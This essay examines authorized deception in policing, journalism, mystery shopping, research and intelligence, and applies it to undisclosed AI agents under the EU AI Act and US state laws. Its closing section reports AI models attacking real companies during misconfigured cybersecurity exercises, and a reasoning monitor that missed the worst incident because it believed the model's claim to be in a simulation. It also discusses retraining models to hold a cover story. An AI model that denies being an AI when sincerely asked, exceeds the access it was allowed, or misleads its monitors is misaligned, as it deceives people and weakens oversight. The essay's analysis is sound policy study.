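# Authorized Deception in Policing, Journalism, Mystery Shopping and Intelligence, and Its Lessons for AI Agents That Do Not Disclose Themselves

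## What authorized deception is, and what AI nondisclosure means

Authorized deception is deception that an institution lets its own people practice on outsiders, under rules about who may permit it and how far it may go. Undercover police work is the best-known example, but a much smaller one raises most of the same questions. A health regulator wants to find out whether the doctors in an insurer's directory really take new patients, so it uses software to phone a clinic and pose as a patient. The software gives a name, mentions a recent move to the area and asks how soon a doctor could see a new patient. The receptionist checks the calendar and offers an appointment three weeks away. The caller says it will think about it and hangs up.

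Only the software in this story is invented. The method is usually called a secret shopper survey. As NHeLP (2024), the National Health Law Program, an American advocacy group, describes it, a caller poses as a patient or a patient's relative, follows a script that anticipates questions, and tries to get an appointment. In one such survey, Pennsylvania had callers place 28,161 calls for 7,753 simulated patients, and they found no doctor for a fifth of those patients after trying ten listed ones. Software that phones on someone's behalf already exists. *INSURE-Dial* (2026), a dataset for checking automated calls, notes that health care providers have begun to use AI agents to phone insurers for their clinical staff.

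The principal is the person or body for whom the agent acts, which in the story is the regulator. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) describes the same relation in politics, and adds that the agent owes the principal an account of what it did. The target is the person or organization the principal means to deceive, which here is the clinic, and the receptionist insofar as he speaks for it. A bystander is anyone else the agent deceives or records, such as a patient at the desk whose name and complaint the recording picks up.

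### Four acts that look like one

The receptionist wrongly believes that he spoke to a human being and that a patient needs a doctor. Different acts caused these two beliefs, and a rule that permits one act does not necessarily permit the other.

Nondisclosure means that an AI system deals with a person without saying that it is an AI. The system states nothing false, but a receptionist who takes its call assumes that it is human, because nearly every caller he has dealt with was. Whether this counts as deception depends on the definition. The philosopher Sissela Bok's *Lying* (1978) defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes false and makes in order to deceive. Silence is not a lie under this definition, but silence and manner can still deceive. Fullinwider's *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* gives the example of a doctor who has seen bad preliminary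 results and cheerfully tells the patient that the results will come tomorrow.

Software may have no intention, which is a problem for any definition of deception that requires one. Judith Simon, an ethicist at the University of Hamburg, drops the requirement in *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (2025), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog. Simon counts a person's mistaken belief that a chatbot is human as deception whether or not anybody intended it, since the harm can be the same and intent is hard to prove. Simon admits that this blurs the line between being deceived and making a mistake. The dispute hardly matters in the clinic case, because the regulator chose a voice that sounds human and knows the receptionist will conclude that the caller is human.

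Active denial differs from nondisclosure because the system, when asked, says that it is human or that it is not an AI. By then the receptionist has become suspicious and taken the only precaution open to him, asking directly, and a false answer makes that precaution useless. Writers on the police drew a similar distinction long before AI. *When Doing Wrong Means Doing Right*, which discusses police who mislead the press, rejects outright lies to reporters. It would accept at most passive deception, where reporters draw their own inferences from a staged event, and only for a serious offense, when there is no alternative and after a high-level review.

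A cover identity is a false name, history or role that hides who someone is or whom they work for. The new patient is one. A cover identity is independent of the first two acts. The software could open the call by saying it is an AI assistant booking for a patient, which would disclose the AI but keep the false story about the patient. A shop's chatbot that lets customers take it for a human clerk conceals that it is an AI but has no cover identity, since it really does work for the shop. Some callers need neither kind of concealment. The interviewer in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) told people at the start of each survey that they were speaking with an AI and let them end the call.

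Manipulation concerns what a person does more than what he believes. An agent manipulates someone when it steers his choice by playing on fear, pity or habit instead of giving him reasons. If the software invents chest pains, or pleads until the receptionist gives way, he may fit in a nonexistent patient ahead of a real one. The pleading need not contain any false statements. Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* defines deception and manipulation separately, and argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards on both than people ordinarily apply to each other.

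### The human practices

Human agents have no machine nature to hide, so the nearest counterpart to AI nondisclosure is staying silent about their job, and the nearest counterpart to active denial is answering falsely when asked "are you a cop?" According to *Lies, True Lies, and Conscious Deception* (2008), police officers deceive by omission, conceal their identity and even deny being officers to gather evidence. *Bait, Mask, and Ruse* adds that officers may hide their purpose from people who know they are police, as when they give a suspect a false reason to open the door.

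In undercover policing, an officer joins or befriends a group under a false identity to gather evidence or prevent a crime. The officer may keep silent about being police or deny it, and may use some manipulation to win people's trust, but courts do not allow the officer to talk someone into a crime that person would not otherwise have committed.

Undercover journalists take a job or pose as customers to get stories they cannot get openly. *An Overview of Undercover Investigations in Journalism and Political Activism* recalls an early reporter who told doctors she was pregnant to write about abortion, and who was startled to find herself becoming "somewhat of an adept at deceit." If the story matters enough to the public, editors who accept the practice let reporters conceal that they are journalists, use a cover identity and make the denials needed to keep it up. Reporters may not coax the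 target into the misconduct.

In mystery shopping, someone poses as an ordinary customer to see how a business or clinic treats the public. The shopper only has to keep up a cover identity and not disclose the test, though a script may include a denial. Manipulating staff would spoil the measurement, since a shopper who begs for an appointment learns only how the clinic responds to begging.

Some researchers, mostly in psychology and the social sciences, mislead participants about a study's purpose or plant an actor who poses as another participant. In these studies, manipulation is often the experiment itself, because the researcher changes the situation and watches what people do. An ethics committee must approve the deception first.

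Intelligence officers work abroad using false job titles and sometimes false names, and look for people who will pass them secrets. Intelligence work permits all four acts, including slowly persuading someone to betray an employer or a country.

| Practice | Purpose | Who permits it | Whom it deceives | When the truth comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undercover policing | Evidence of crime, or its prevention | A senior police officer, in some cases with outside approval | Suspects, and the friends and relatives around them | At trial, if there is one; otherwise often never |
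| Investigative journalism | Exposing wrongdoing | An editor | The organization under investigation, its staff and customers | On publication |
| Mystery shopping | Measuring service or compliance with rules | The regulator or company that orders the test, usually by a standing rule | Staff who serve the public | In published or internal results; the individual employee may never know |
| Research deception | Observing behavior that full knowledge would change | An ethics committee | Participants in the study | In a debriefing, usually soon after the session or study ends |
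| Intelligence cover | Secret information about foreign states and security threats | The agency, under powers that law or ministers give it | Foreign officials, recruits, and the officer's own acquaintances | Decades later, or never |

In the third column, research differs from the other fields because an ethics committee must be independent of the people running the study. Elsewhere, an editor wants the story, a police commander wants the arrest and a regulator wants the data. Whoever authorizes deception usually stands to gain from it, which matters more because deception needs a special defense.

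### Why deception needs a justification

Bok's argument for a presumption against lying, as Fullinwider retells it, starts from a world where nobody made a habit of telling the truth. People there would have to check every timetable, textbook and diagnosis for themselves, and most could never learn enough to do so. Everybody therefore gains from a general practice of truth-telling, including the liar, because a lie works only on people who expect the truth. The liar wants others to keep up the practice while he exempts himself, and Bok objects that he has no grounds for thinking himself so special. Bok concludes that there is a strong presumption against lying, the Principle of Veracity, which good enough reasons can overcome. The receptionist's patience with strangers on the phone is a small part of the trust that this practice sustains, and the regulator's software relies on it.

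Kantians object to deception because it wrongs the person deceived. According to *Why Police Shouldn't Be Allowed to Lie to Suspects*, an officer who lies to a suspect subverts that person's capacity for reasoned choice and uses him as a mere means, which is wrong even when the goal is to protect the public. Few institutions could follow so strict a rule, and it is harder to defend in emergencies. *The Police Can Lie to You* (2026), on the Blog of the APA, considers an active kidnapping in which police question someone who may know who the suspect is or where to find him. The essay finds it plausible that officers who may justifiably use force to seize a person may also lie to make the arrest easier. A clinic's appointment calendar does not present an emergency, so the regulator needs a different justification.

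Bok offers a procedure for deciding whether a lie is justified. The person tempted to lie must first look for a truthful alternative, then weigh the good and harm, including the harm to truth-telling in general. But liars are poor judges of their own case, because reasons that look ample to them almost never look ample to the person lied to. Bok therefore asks them to consult others, first friends and colleagues, then people with quite different outlooks and commitments. A lie passes this publicity test if a reasonable public that knew the reasons would endorse it. Someone with no time to ask may have to imagine the answer or defend the lie afterward, but an institution that plans thousands of deceptions a year has time to consult the people it affects before it starts. Bok suggested that public debate could set standards for deception in national security.

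The ordinary secret shopper survey does fairly well on this test. A regulator can tell clinics and patients that callers will pose as patients every year, keep the calls short, and avoid taking appointments away from real patients. Some receptionists will resent the survey. But the truthful alternative, relying on insurers' own directories, has failed. NHeLP describes persistent errors in the directories and "ghost networks" of listed doctors whom patients cannot see.

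That defense applies to the cover identity but not to the other false belief, that the caller was human. The regulator would have to explain separately why the software must pass for a person, perhaps because clinics treat automated callers worse, which would make the results misleading. It would also have to consider a harm that does not arise with human callers. People who discover that they were talking to a machine may lose trust in the institution that used it and, as Simon warns, even in communication generally. Part of this harm would fall on sick people who phone a clinic where staff have begun to doubt callers.

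### Public practice, secret use

A practice that relies on surprise can still pass a publicity test, because the practice can be made public without revealing each use of it. CMS, the US agency that oversees the federal health insurance marketplace, publishes a technical guide to secret shopper surveys of waiting times, including the codes for recording the outcome of each call. A clinic can study the whole guide and still not know which caller is the shopper. Publication may even help, since a clinic that expects a test at any moment has a reason to keep its listing accurate. A free-riding liar could not announce the practice this way without undermining it.

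Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, takes his terms for the distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. A secret is shallow if outsiders know that something is being withheld from them, and deep if they have no idea that it exists. The target of a shallow secret can investigate, complain or take precautions, while the target of a deep one can do none of these. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* discusses the political theorist Dennis Thompson's condition for legitimate state secrecy, which is "second order publicity about first order secrecy." Pozen describes this as a sequence in which the public first decides what officials may conceal, officials then conceal it, and the public later judges them. He doubts that anyone can consent to a deep secret in this way, because people cannot rationally agree to actions they will not understand at all.

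These terms also explain why active denial is worse than silence. Once it is common knowledge that some callers are undisclosed software, the receptionist's ignorance is shallow, and he can ask. If the system then says it is human, he loses most of the benefit of that knowledge. The regulator could still defend denial openly, but it would have to tell clinic managers in advance that its software will lie when asked directly, which is much harder than telling them that some callers will be undisclosed software.

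Research ethics faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because deceiving participants conflicts with informed consent. Clarke's *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research* proposes indirect consent as a way for some participants to choose, rationally and autonomously, to take part despite the deception. Deception in policing has often been much less public. In the United States and Western Europe, undercover work long went on with little legislation or systematic regulation, in what Ross's *The Place of Covert Surveillance in Democratic Societies* calls "a twilight of legality." *Breaking the Law to Enforce It* (2009) calls the crimes that American police authorize their undercover officers to commit "secret, unaccountable." Although everyone knew that undercover officers existed, far fewer people knew what those officers were allowed to do, so the practice was only partly public.

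The main objection to the test also concerns how much of the rule must be public. It applies both to Bok's version and to Kant's older one, which holds that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the rule behind it, is incompatible with being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that the verdict depends on how generally one phrases the rule. "We will raid the mafia on this date" defeats itself once announced, but nobody thinks the raid is unjust for that reason. Almost any action passes if its rule is phrased broadly enough. "The regulator will phone this clinic at ten on Tuesday, posing as a Mrs. Hall" fails, while "Officials may deceive people when a legitimate goal requires it" passes, even though it would permit nearly every abuse in the history of undercover work. Kant does not say how general the rule should be.

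A more radical objection to the publicity requirement comes from the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who thought that some acts may be right only if they stay secret, because open approval would spread them. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have pressed this objection against Brad Hooker, who defends the requirement in *Publicity in morality* (2010). Sidgwick's reasoning fits undisclosed AI callers uncomfortably well, since a few would do little damage but millions might ruin telephone communication. But outsiders cannot check that a secret practice has stayed rare, and Pozen points out that officials who keep a deep secret have no solid basis to believe the public would have agreed to it.

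The objection about generality is sound, so the publicity test cannot work as a formula. It can still require the published rule to be specific enough that an agent could break it and an outsider could tell. For an institution that deceives people, such a rule has six parts: permission, limits, records, audit, disclosure and remedy. The first two cover who must approve a deception before it starts, which of the four acts the approval covers, and against whom. The agent and the principal must keep specified records of the cover identity and of each use, and someone outside the chain that gave permission must audit them. The rule also sets when the target, the bystanders or the public find out. Finally, it provides a remedy for people whom the agent deceived outside the rules, which in the clinic's case could include a patient who waited longer because a machine had obtained an appointment.

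## When AI systems must identify themselves, and who is exempt

In the European Union, the software that phoned the clinic would have to tell the receptionist what it is. Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires the makers of AI systems that deal directly with people to design them so that those people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system" (ai-act-law.eu, *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*). It exempts exchanges that are obviously artificial and systems that the law authorizes for work against crime. Other parts of the Act exclude some research and all purely national security uses from its scope.

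The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained the article on 20 July in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission wrote them partly for the national regulators who enforce the article and can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

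### Who has to disclose, and what

The duty falls on the provider, the company or public body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system and has different duties, such as labeling deep fakes. If the regulator bought its calling software, the vendor had to build the disclosure in, but if the regulator's own staff wrote it, the regulator is the provider. An American vendor whose software phones clinics in Lyon has the same duty, unless it could not foresee that use or did not authorize it. A private person who uses an agent for personal errands has no deployer's duties, but the provider must still ensure that the agent identifies itself.

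A police commander or an editor approves a particular operation, but Article 50(1) applies much earlier, when a company is designing a product and does not yet know whom the product will call. A principal that wants to use an undisclosed AI agent therefore needs a provider that may lawfully build one, even if the principal reviews its own plans carefully.

The duty to disclose covers only direct interaction between an AI system and a person. The European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, gives four conditions: the system must count as AI, allow a genuine two-way exchange, communicate directly with the other party, and have a human at the other end. The system may start the conversation, and one message with one reply is enough. A receptionist answering a company's phone counts as a person here, since the guidelines include people who represent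 a legal entity. The duty does not apply when two programs exchange data in the background.

If a customer service worker uses AI suggestions to write to a customer, the customer is not interacting with the AI, so Article 50(1) does not require disclosure. The European Commission warns, however, that the mere possibility of human intervention does not remove the duty to disclose. A human must properly review the AI's text and send it as the recipient's main correspondent. An undercover officer or reporter who does this with every message falls outside Article 50(1), even if AI drafted nearly all of them.

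Under the guidelines, a system on the phone should say something like "This is an AI-powered assistant" at the start of the call. A distinctive tone, the word "assistant" or a notice in the terms and conditions is not enough by itself. One clear announcement is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice or conversations with children. If the receptionist hands the phone to a doctor, the agent must disclose again, because this is the doctor's first interaction with it.

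Paragraph 31 of the guidelines requires AI agents to disclose not only that they are AI but also the person on whose behalf they act. The Commission's reason is accountability. Agents make bookings, negotiate and sign contracts, and the other party needs to know who authorized the agent and who will answer for what it does. Yet Article 50(1) itself mentions only the fact that the system is an AI, so a provider that challenged the extra duty in court would have a respectable argument that the Commission had added to the law.

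The outcome of such a challenge would matter a great deal to the clinic's regulator. The regulator's software could satisfy the words of the Act and keep its cover identity by announcing that it is an AI calling for a new patient. Under paragraph 31 it would have to name the regulator, which would reveal the test before the receptionist looked for an appointment.

Paragraph 40 requires providers to make sure that the system discloses that it is an AI whenever someone asks, and also when the conversation suggests that the person is probably confused about this. The Commission made this rule stricter after its May consultation draft, which only "encouraged" providers to do so (European Commission, 2026). AKOS's *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, the Slovenian communications regulator's explanation of the final text, also treats an answer as compulsory.

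Wherever Article 50(1) applies, an AI system that denies being a machine is in breach, even if it announced itself earlier, because a false answer defeats the purpose of the duty. The Commission says that the duty exists so that people can make informed decisions, avoid relying too much on a system and decide how far to trust it. People miss announcements, forget them in long conversations or join halfway through. Someone who asks "am I talking to a machine?" has shown that the notice did not work for them, and a false answer then misleads them when they care most.

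### Obvious cases

A provider need not disclose that people are interacting with an AI system if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The standard comes from EU consumer law, and the provider must apply it to the people likely to encounter the system, including any children or elderly people who may be among them. The exemption covers coding tools that only professional developers use and characters in a single-player video game. It does not cover a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal or a help desk chatbot whose replies people may take for a human's.

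The European Commission limits the exception for obvious AI to cases where an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission does not consider it enough that people know a caller could be an AI, because they may still fail to recognize one. The exception therefore does not help an agent that hides what it is.

### Systems authorized for work against crime

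Only the exception for crime openly allows covert agents. It covers systems that the law authorizes to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute criminal offenses. The Commission's first example is an "AI-undercover agent," and another is a system that human investigators control while it communicates with people who may be involved in crime. Public authorities other than the police can use the exception if the law gives them the task.

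The exception applies only if the authorizing law specifies the purposes and circumstances of use and protects the rights of third parties. It also depends on how the system is used, so a system that poses as a drug buyer must still identify itself when the police force has it answer routine inquiries. Systems through which the public reports crimes must always disclose that they are AI, which protects victims and witnesses who might otherwise think they are talking to an officer. The exception removes only the duty to inform, so rules about documenting evidence, disclosing it to the defense and admitting it in court still apply.

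It is less clear how specific the authorizing law must be. The May draft required it to specify the AI system, but the July text dropped this requirement. Paragraph 47 now says that the law need not name or approve a particular system if the use generally falls within an activity the law already authorizes. On that reading, a statute written for human undercover officers might also cover software. But paragraph 109, which compares this exception with a looser one for emotion recognition, says that Article 50's other exceptions require "an explicit law authorising the non-transparent use." A prosecutor will cite paragraph 47, but a defense lawyer who cites paragraph 109 will have the better textual argument. The Act requires that the law "authorise" an undisclosed AI agent but only that it "permit" undisclosed emotion recognition, and the two verbs ought to differ in meaning.

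In January 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU countries press for law enforcement considerations in AI law guidelines* that a letter led by Ireland and backed by 23 member states asked that the Act's guidelines not undermine law enforcement. An informal body of senior police officers had also worked extensively to weaken the safeguards in the Act itself, according to *Automating Authority*, a report by Statewatch, a group that monitors European policing. Statewatch's director, Chris Jones, says in *EU’s secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report* that the Act's exemptions will severely limit people's ability to know when someone is using AI against them.

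The most detailed criticism of this exception comes from a personal blog post about the May draft, ava's *concerning law enforcement exemptions in the draft AI act transparency guidelines*. In it, ava accepts that disclosure would ruin some investigations, such as those into child exploitation, but objects that the draft set no minimum safeguards and did not require a judge's approval each time, even though the technology makes deception easy to repeat and reaches suspects' friends and relatives. The blogger also fears entrapment, and expects that defendants and journalists will find it harder to tell which messages in a case came from a machine.

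The Commission's draft said that security companies and banks might use the exception if a law authorized them, which the blog had criticized. The final version mentions only public authorities. The Act does not say who must operate the system, so a private firm authorized by statute could still try to use the exception, but it can no longer cite the Commission in support. The final version also makes clear that the rules of evidence still apply, which partly answers the concern about defendants.

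The complaint about safeguards still stands, because the guidelines repeat the Act's phrase "appropriate safeguards" without listing any. Of the six parts of a checkable rule, the exception requires permission and some limits on purpose. The permission must take the form of a law, but each operation does not need approval. The exception leaves records, audit and later disclosure to national law. It also does little to provide a remedy. Anyone affected by a breach of the Act may complain to a regulator, but a person who never learns that he spoke to an AI has no reason to complain.

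### Research and national security

The Act does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. In an example from the guidelines, researchers who build a talking system to test whether people can tell it from a human need not have it disclose that it is an AI. Research ethics standards and data protection law still apply to them, and if they later use the same system in a call center, it must identify itself.

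The scope of the research exemption depends mainly on the word "solely". A company cannot avoid disclosure by calling a trial on its customers an experiment, because the Act's separate exclusion for testing before a product's release does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A university team that studied access to doctors with an AI caller it built for the study might qualify. The regulator's survey probably would not, even if a statistician designed the sample, because its purpose is to check compliance. Researchers who rent a commercial chatbot have a more doubtful claim, because nobody built that product only for science.

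The widest exemption is for national security. Article 2(3), as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 2*, excludes from the Act any system used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes," whatever type of entity uses it. Article 50 therefore does not require an intelligence agency to have an authorizing law or safeguards for third parties when it gives an AI agent a false name and job. The same applies to a private contractor working for the agency.

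Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that this exclusion goes further than EU law allows. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice held that the national security exception covers purely governmental activity, and that EU rules apply once a state imposes obligations on private companies. The Act does not make this distinction, so the Court may narrow the exclusion. National security is also hard to separate from ordinary public security, since terrorism can belong to both.

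In practice, the word "exclusively" may limit the exclusion before any court ruling does. Verfassungsblog points out that a system must comply with the Act if police also use it for law enforcement. A vendor that sells to both an intelligence agency and a police force would need two versions, or one that meets the police conditions. Data protection law may also apply where the agency's system relies on personal data that private companies collected.

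### No opening for reporters or mystery shoppers

Neither undercover journalism nor commercial mystery shopping has an exemption from Article 50(1). The guidelines discuss journalists in connection with published work. A newspaper may print AI-generated text without a label if an editor has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This exception concerns what the newspaper tells its readers, so it does not cover an AI agent that applies for a job at a care home to report on it. However important the story is, the agent must say that it is an AI and, if the Commission is right about paragraph 31, that it works for the newspaper.

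Mystery shopping is usually not exempt either. A public regulator could try the exception for crime, but that requires a criminal offense and a law that authorizes the use, and an out-of-date list of doctors is usually a regulatory failure. A private chain testing its own shops cannot invoke the exception at all. A realistic voice may also create a second duty, because deployers must label deep fakes, and the Commission says AI-generated personas can be deep fakes even when they imitate no real individual.

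| Practice | Opening for an undisclosed AI agent in the EU | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Undercover policing | Yes, by exception to Article 50(1) | A law authorizes the use and protects third parties |
| Intelligence cover | Yes, the Act does not apply | The system serves only national security, defense or military purposes |
| Research deception | Yes, the Act does not apply | The system exists solely for scientific research |
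| Investigative journalism | No | A human may still review and send AI-drafted messages |
| Mystery shopping | No | A human may still review and send AI-drafted messages |

These rules and exemptions have little to do with how much harm each practice does. EU law forbids an undisclosed AI agent to make a three-minute call about an appointment, which is among the mildest deceptions any institution practices, yet the Act attaches no conditions to recruiting a spy, which can ruin a life. The difference can be defended on the grounds that states answer to courts and parliaments in ways that a marketing firm does not, but only where a court or parliament actually examines what the agents do.

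### State laws in the United States

American states have written narrower rules, each covering a particular kind of interaction. California's 2018 bot law prohibits using a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, but only if the bot's user also intends to deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A bot that clearly discloses what it is does not break the law. The law applies to automated accounts on websites and apps, so it does not cover a phone call to a clinic.

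California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, applies regardless of intent. It covers systems that offer something like a social relationship, and the operator must disclose that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. The operator must also send a reminder at least every three hours to users it knows are minors. The law exempts bots that a business uses only for customer service.

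Utah's 2024 law, as amended in 2025, requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose this when the customer clearly and unambiguously asks. Members of licensed professions must disclose it without being asked when they use AI in high-risk interactions, such as giving medical or financial advice. An ordinary shop in Utah may therefore stay silent about its AI until a customer asks, but it may not deny using it. Maine's 2025 statute is stricter with shops. It requires notice whenever AI in trade or commerce might lead a reasonable consumer to believe they are dealing with a human, whether or not they ask.

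None of these statutes, as enacted, has a police exception like the EU's, and they hardly need one. An AI persona that talks to a suspected trafficker is not usually selling him anything, seeking his vote or offering him companionship as a product. Mystery shoppers and undercover reporters fall outside the Utah and Maine laws because those laws protect customers from businesses, and here the customer deceives the business. These laws would mostly not apply to a clinic call in Salt Lake City like the one Article 50(1) forbids in Lyon, though other laws, such as those on recording calls, might still prohibit it.

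Federal law could displace the state rules. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for proposed federal legislation that would override conflicting state laws. But an executive order cannot override a state statute by itself, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

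### What developers let their models do

A principal that is legally exempt from disclosure still needs a model that will pose as human. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company published in January 2026 and uses to train its general-access models, lets businesses give Claude a different name and personality but does not let them make it deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. The word "sincerely" allows for fiction, since a user who has set up a role-play and asks a character whether it is human already knows the answer.

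The constitution's honesty standard also covers people who are not Claude's users, so Claude should basically never lie to a receptionist who picks up the phone, or to anyone else it deals with. Using a product name is easy to defend under this standard, because the public can know that companies put their own names on models they rent. The story about a new patient who has just moved to the area is harder to defend, because the receptionist is meant to believe and act on it. Claude might therefore balk at the cover identity before anyone asked whether it was human.

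OpenAI has relied more on rules for its customers. The 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, included a rule against misleading users through false statements or by withholding important facts, but this was a default that explicit instructions could change. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid people who use its services to manipulate or deceive others, including by impersonation. A customer who breaks these policies may lose access, but the model may already have followed the customer's instructions.

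A legal exemption removes the provider's duty to disclose, but it gives nobody a right to the model's cooperation. If a suspect types "are you a bot?" during an approved police operation authorized by statute, Article 50(1) no longer requires a truthful answer, and national law may allow a false one. A model that has learned Anthropic's rule should still refuse to give a false answer, and an evasive reply could expose the operation. Because training is imperfect, the police could not be sure in advance which answer the model would give.

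The force has some ways around this. A human officer can take over the keyboard when the suspect grows wary. The force can ask a developer for a specially trained model, since Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models. Or it can retrain an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, to maintain the cover story. In that case no developer can refuse, and any authorization procedure that included the model's refusal of improper orders as a safeguard loses that safeguard.

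## How an AI agent differs from a human who works under cover

A police force that retrains an open-weight model to maintain a cover story need not worry that the model will refuse, but it loses safeguards it could take for granted with an officer. The rules for undercover work were developed for people, who draw a salary, can hold only a limited number of conversations, fear dismissal and can answer for their actions in court. Much of the protection those rules give the public depends on these facts, though lawmakers rarely had reason to write them down.

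| Difference | A human under cover | An AI agent | Safeguard that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number | Long preparation, a few relationships at a time | Cents per message, any number of chats at once | Scarcity, which makes a principal choose its cases |
| Copying | Officers make different mistakes | Every copy has the same weaknesses | Supervision of one agent at a time |
| Records | Notes from memory, some recordings | A log of every message | Audit |
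| Sanctions | Dismissal, prosecution, a broken oath | None that reach the software | Deterrence |
| Testimony | Sworn, and open to cross-examination | An unreliable account of its own reasons | Challenge in court |
| Obedience | Understands the limits and may choose to break them | May misapply them, and not the same way each time | Limits on conduct |

### How well AI systems pass as human

AI systems already pass as human in short text conversations with strangers. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) recounts the main experiments. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran versions of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge chats by text and decides who is human. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 percent of games when its instructions gave it a persona. In an earlier test, they judged the older GPT-4 to be human 49.7 percent of the time, and real people only 66 percent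 of the time. In a game run by Jannai and colleagues, more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot, and those who got a bot recognized it 60 percent of the time. GPT-4.5 dates from early 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced it.

Wellyanto and colleagues set a harder task, called the Personal Imitation Game. A player chats with two people he knows, one of whom is pretending to be the other, and has ten minutes to pick the real one. Ten groups of three friends played 30 rounds without any AI, and the guessers were right in 17, close to the 15 expected by chance. The researchers then built a system to imitate the lead author. It drew on 434,085 messages from a decade of his chats, a personality test, a profile of his writing style and a short autobiography. Twenty of his friends played without knowing that an AI was involved.

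Participants chose the AI over a mutual friend who was also imitating the author in 7 of 10 rounds. When the AI played against the author himself, they chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance. When asked afterward whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 participants said they had suspected it. The AI overused the author's emojis and catchphrases, and it ignored an insult that he would have answered.

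The system ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, so the results probably understate what a current model could do. They also concern an unusually difficult kind of cover. Most undercover agents play an invented person, so the target has no original to compare them with. The game is closer to police taking over an arrested suspect's account and continuing to write to his friends.

### What disclosure costs

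Principals want exemptions from disclosure because they expect people to treat a known machine differently. Xueming Luo and colleagues tested this in a 2019 field experiment in which a financial company made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, using either a chatbot or human staff. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a machine, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80 percent. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

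Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found a similar penalty that year in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Bots drew more cooperation than humans did when players believed the bots were human, but lost this advantage when players knew they were bots.

Newer results are more mixed. Yidan Yin and colleagues reported in 2024 that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human ones, but that labeling the replies as AI-written reduced the effect. In a 2025 experiment with about 1,600 Americans, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found that political messages were equally persuasive with and without a label saying that an AI wrote them. In Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel's 2025 study of 70,000 job applicants, 78 percent of those who could choose between an AI interviewer and a human recruiter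 chose the AI.

The penalty for disclosure seems to depend on what people want from the exchange. A job applicant may prefer a machine that is available at midnight, while a drug dealer who learns that his customer is police software will leave. Lost sales are a poor argument for nondisclosure, because customers would have refused those sales had they known. Mystery shopping falls between these cases. The regulator in the clinic example could measure the penalty directly by disclosing the AI in half its calls and comparing the appointments that clinics offer. If the offers don't differ, the regulator has no reason to conceal the AI.

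### Cheap conversations and identical agents

Each call to the model in the Personal Imitation Game cost 3.9 cents. The AI sent an average of 14 messages in its games against human impersonators, so a ten-minute impersonation cost around 55 cents if each message took one call. In the final round, the author had to play two games at once and switched between two windows to answer each friend. The AI didn't need to switch because a separate copy handled each chat.

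An officer who befriends a suspect may be unavailable for other work for months, so a commander with six undercover officers has to choose which cases to assign them to. That shortage has protected many people whom the police had only slight reason to suspect. AI agents remove the shortage, so a rule has to provide the protection instead, for instance by capping how many people one approval covers.

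Copies of an AI agent can also make the same mistake independently. Several human officers given the same wrong address might all go there, but one of them would probably check with the office first. Anthropic (2026) published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, and it did so in four separate runs that had no contact with one another.

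Copies do not always act alike, however. An internal Anthropic research model broke into outside accounts, then identified its surroundings as real and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the episode, it continued the attack in most reruns. A supervisor who watched only the original run would have expected it to stop every time. A police force should therefore test an agent hundreds of times before approving it, which is easy with software but impossible with a recruit. If testing reveals a flaw, one correction can reach every copy.

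### A full record and a poor witness

An officer writes up a meeting hours later and leaves things out, sometimes on purpose. Software can log an AI agent's every word as it works, along with the written reasoning that many models produce before they act. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. A first filter flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found no further case of comparable severity. An earlier, narrower search had missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts, so even a complete log is useful only if the search covers the relevant part.

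The written reasoning can also mislead the reader. Anthropic tested whether a software monitor that checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness would have caught the incidents. It would have missed the worst one, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, because the monitor treated as true the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation.

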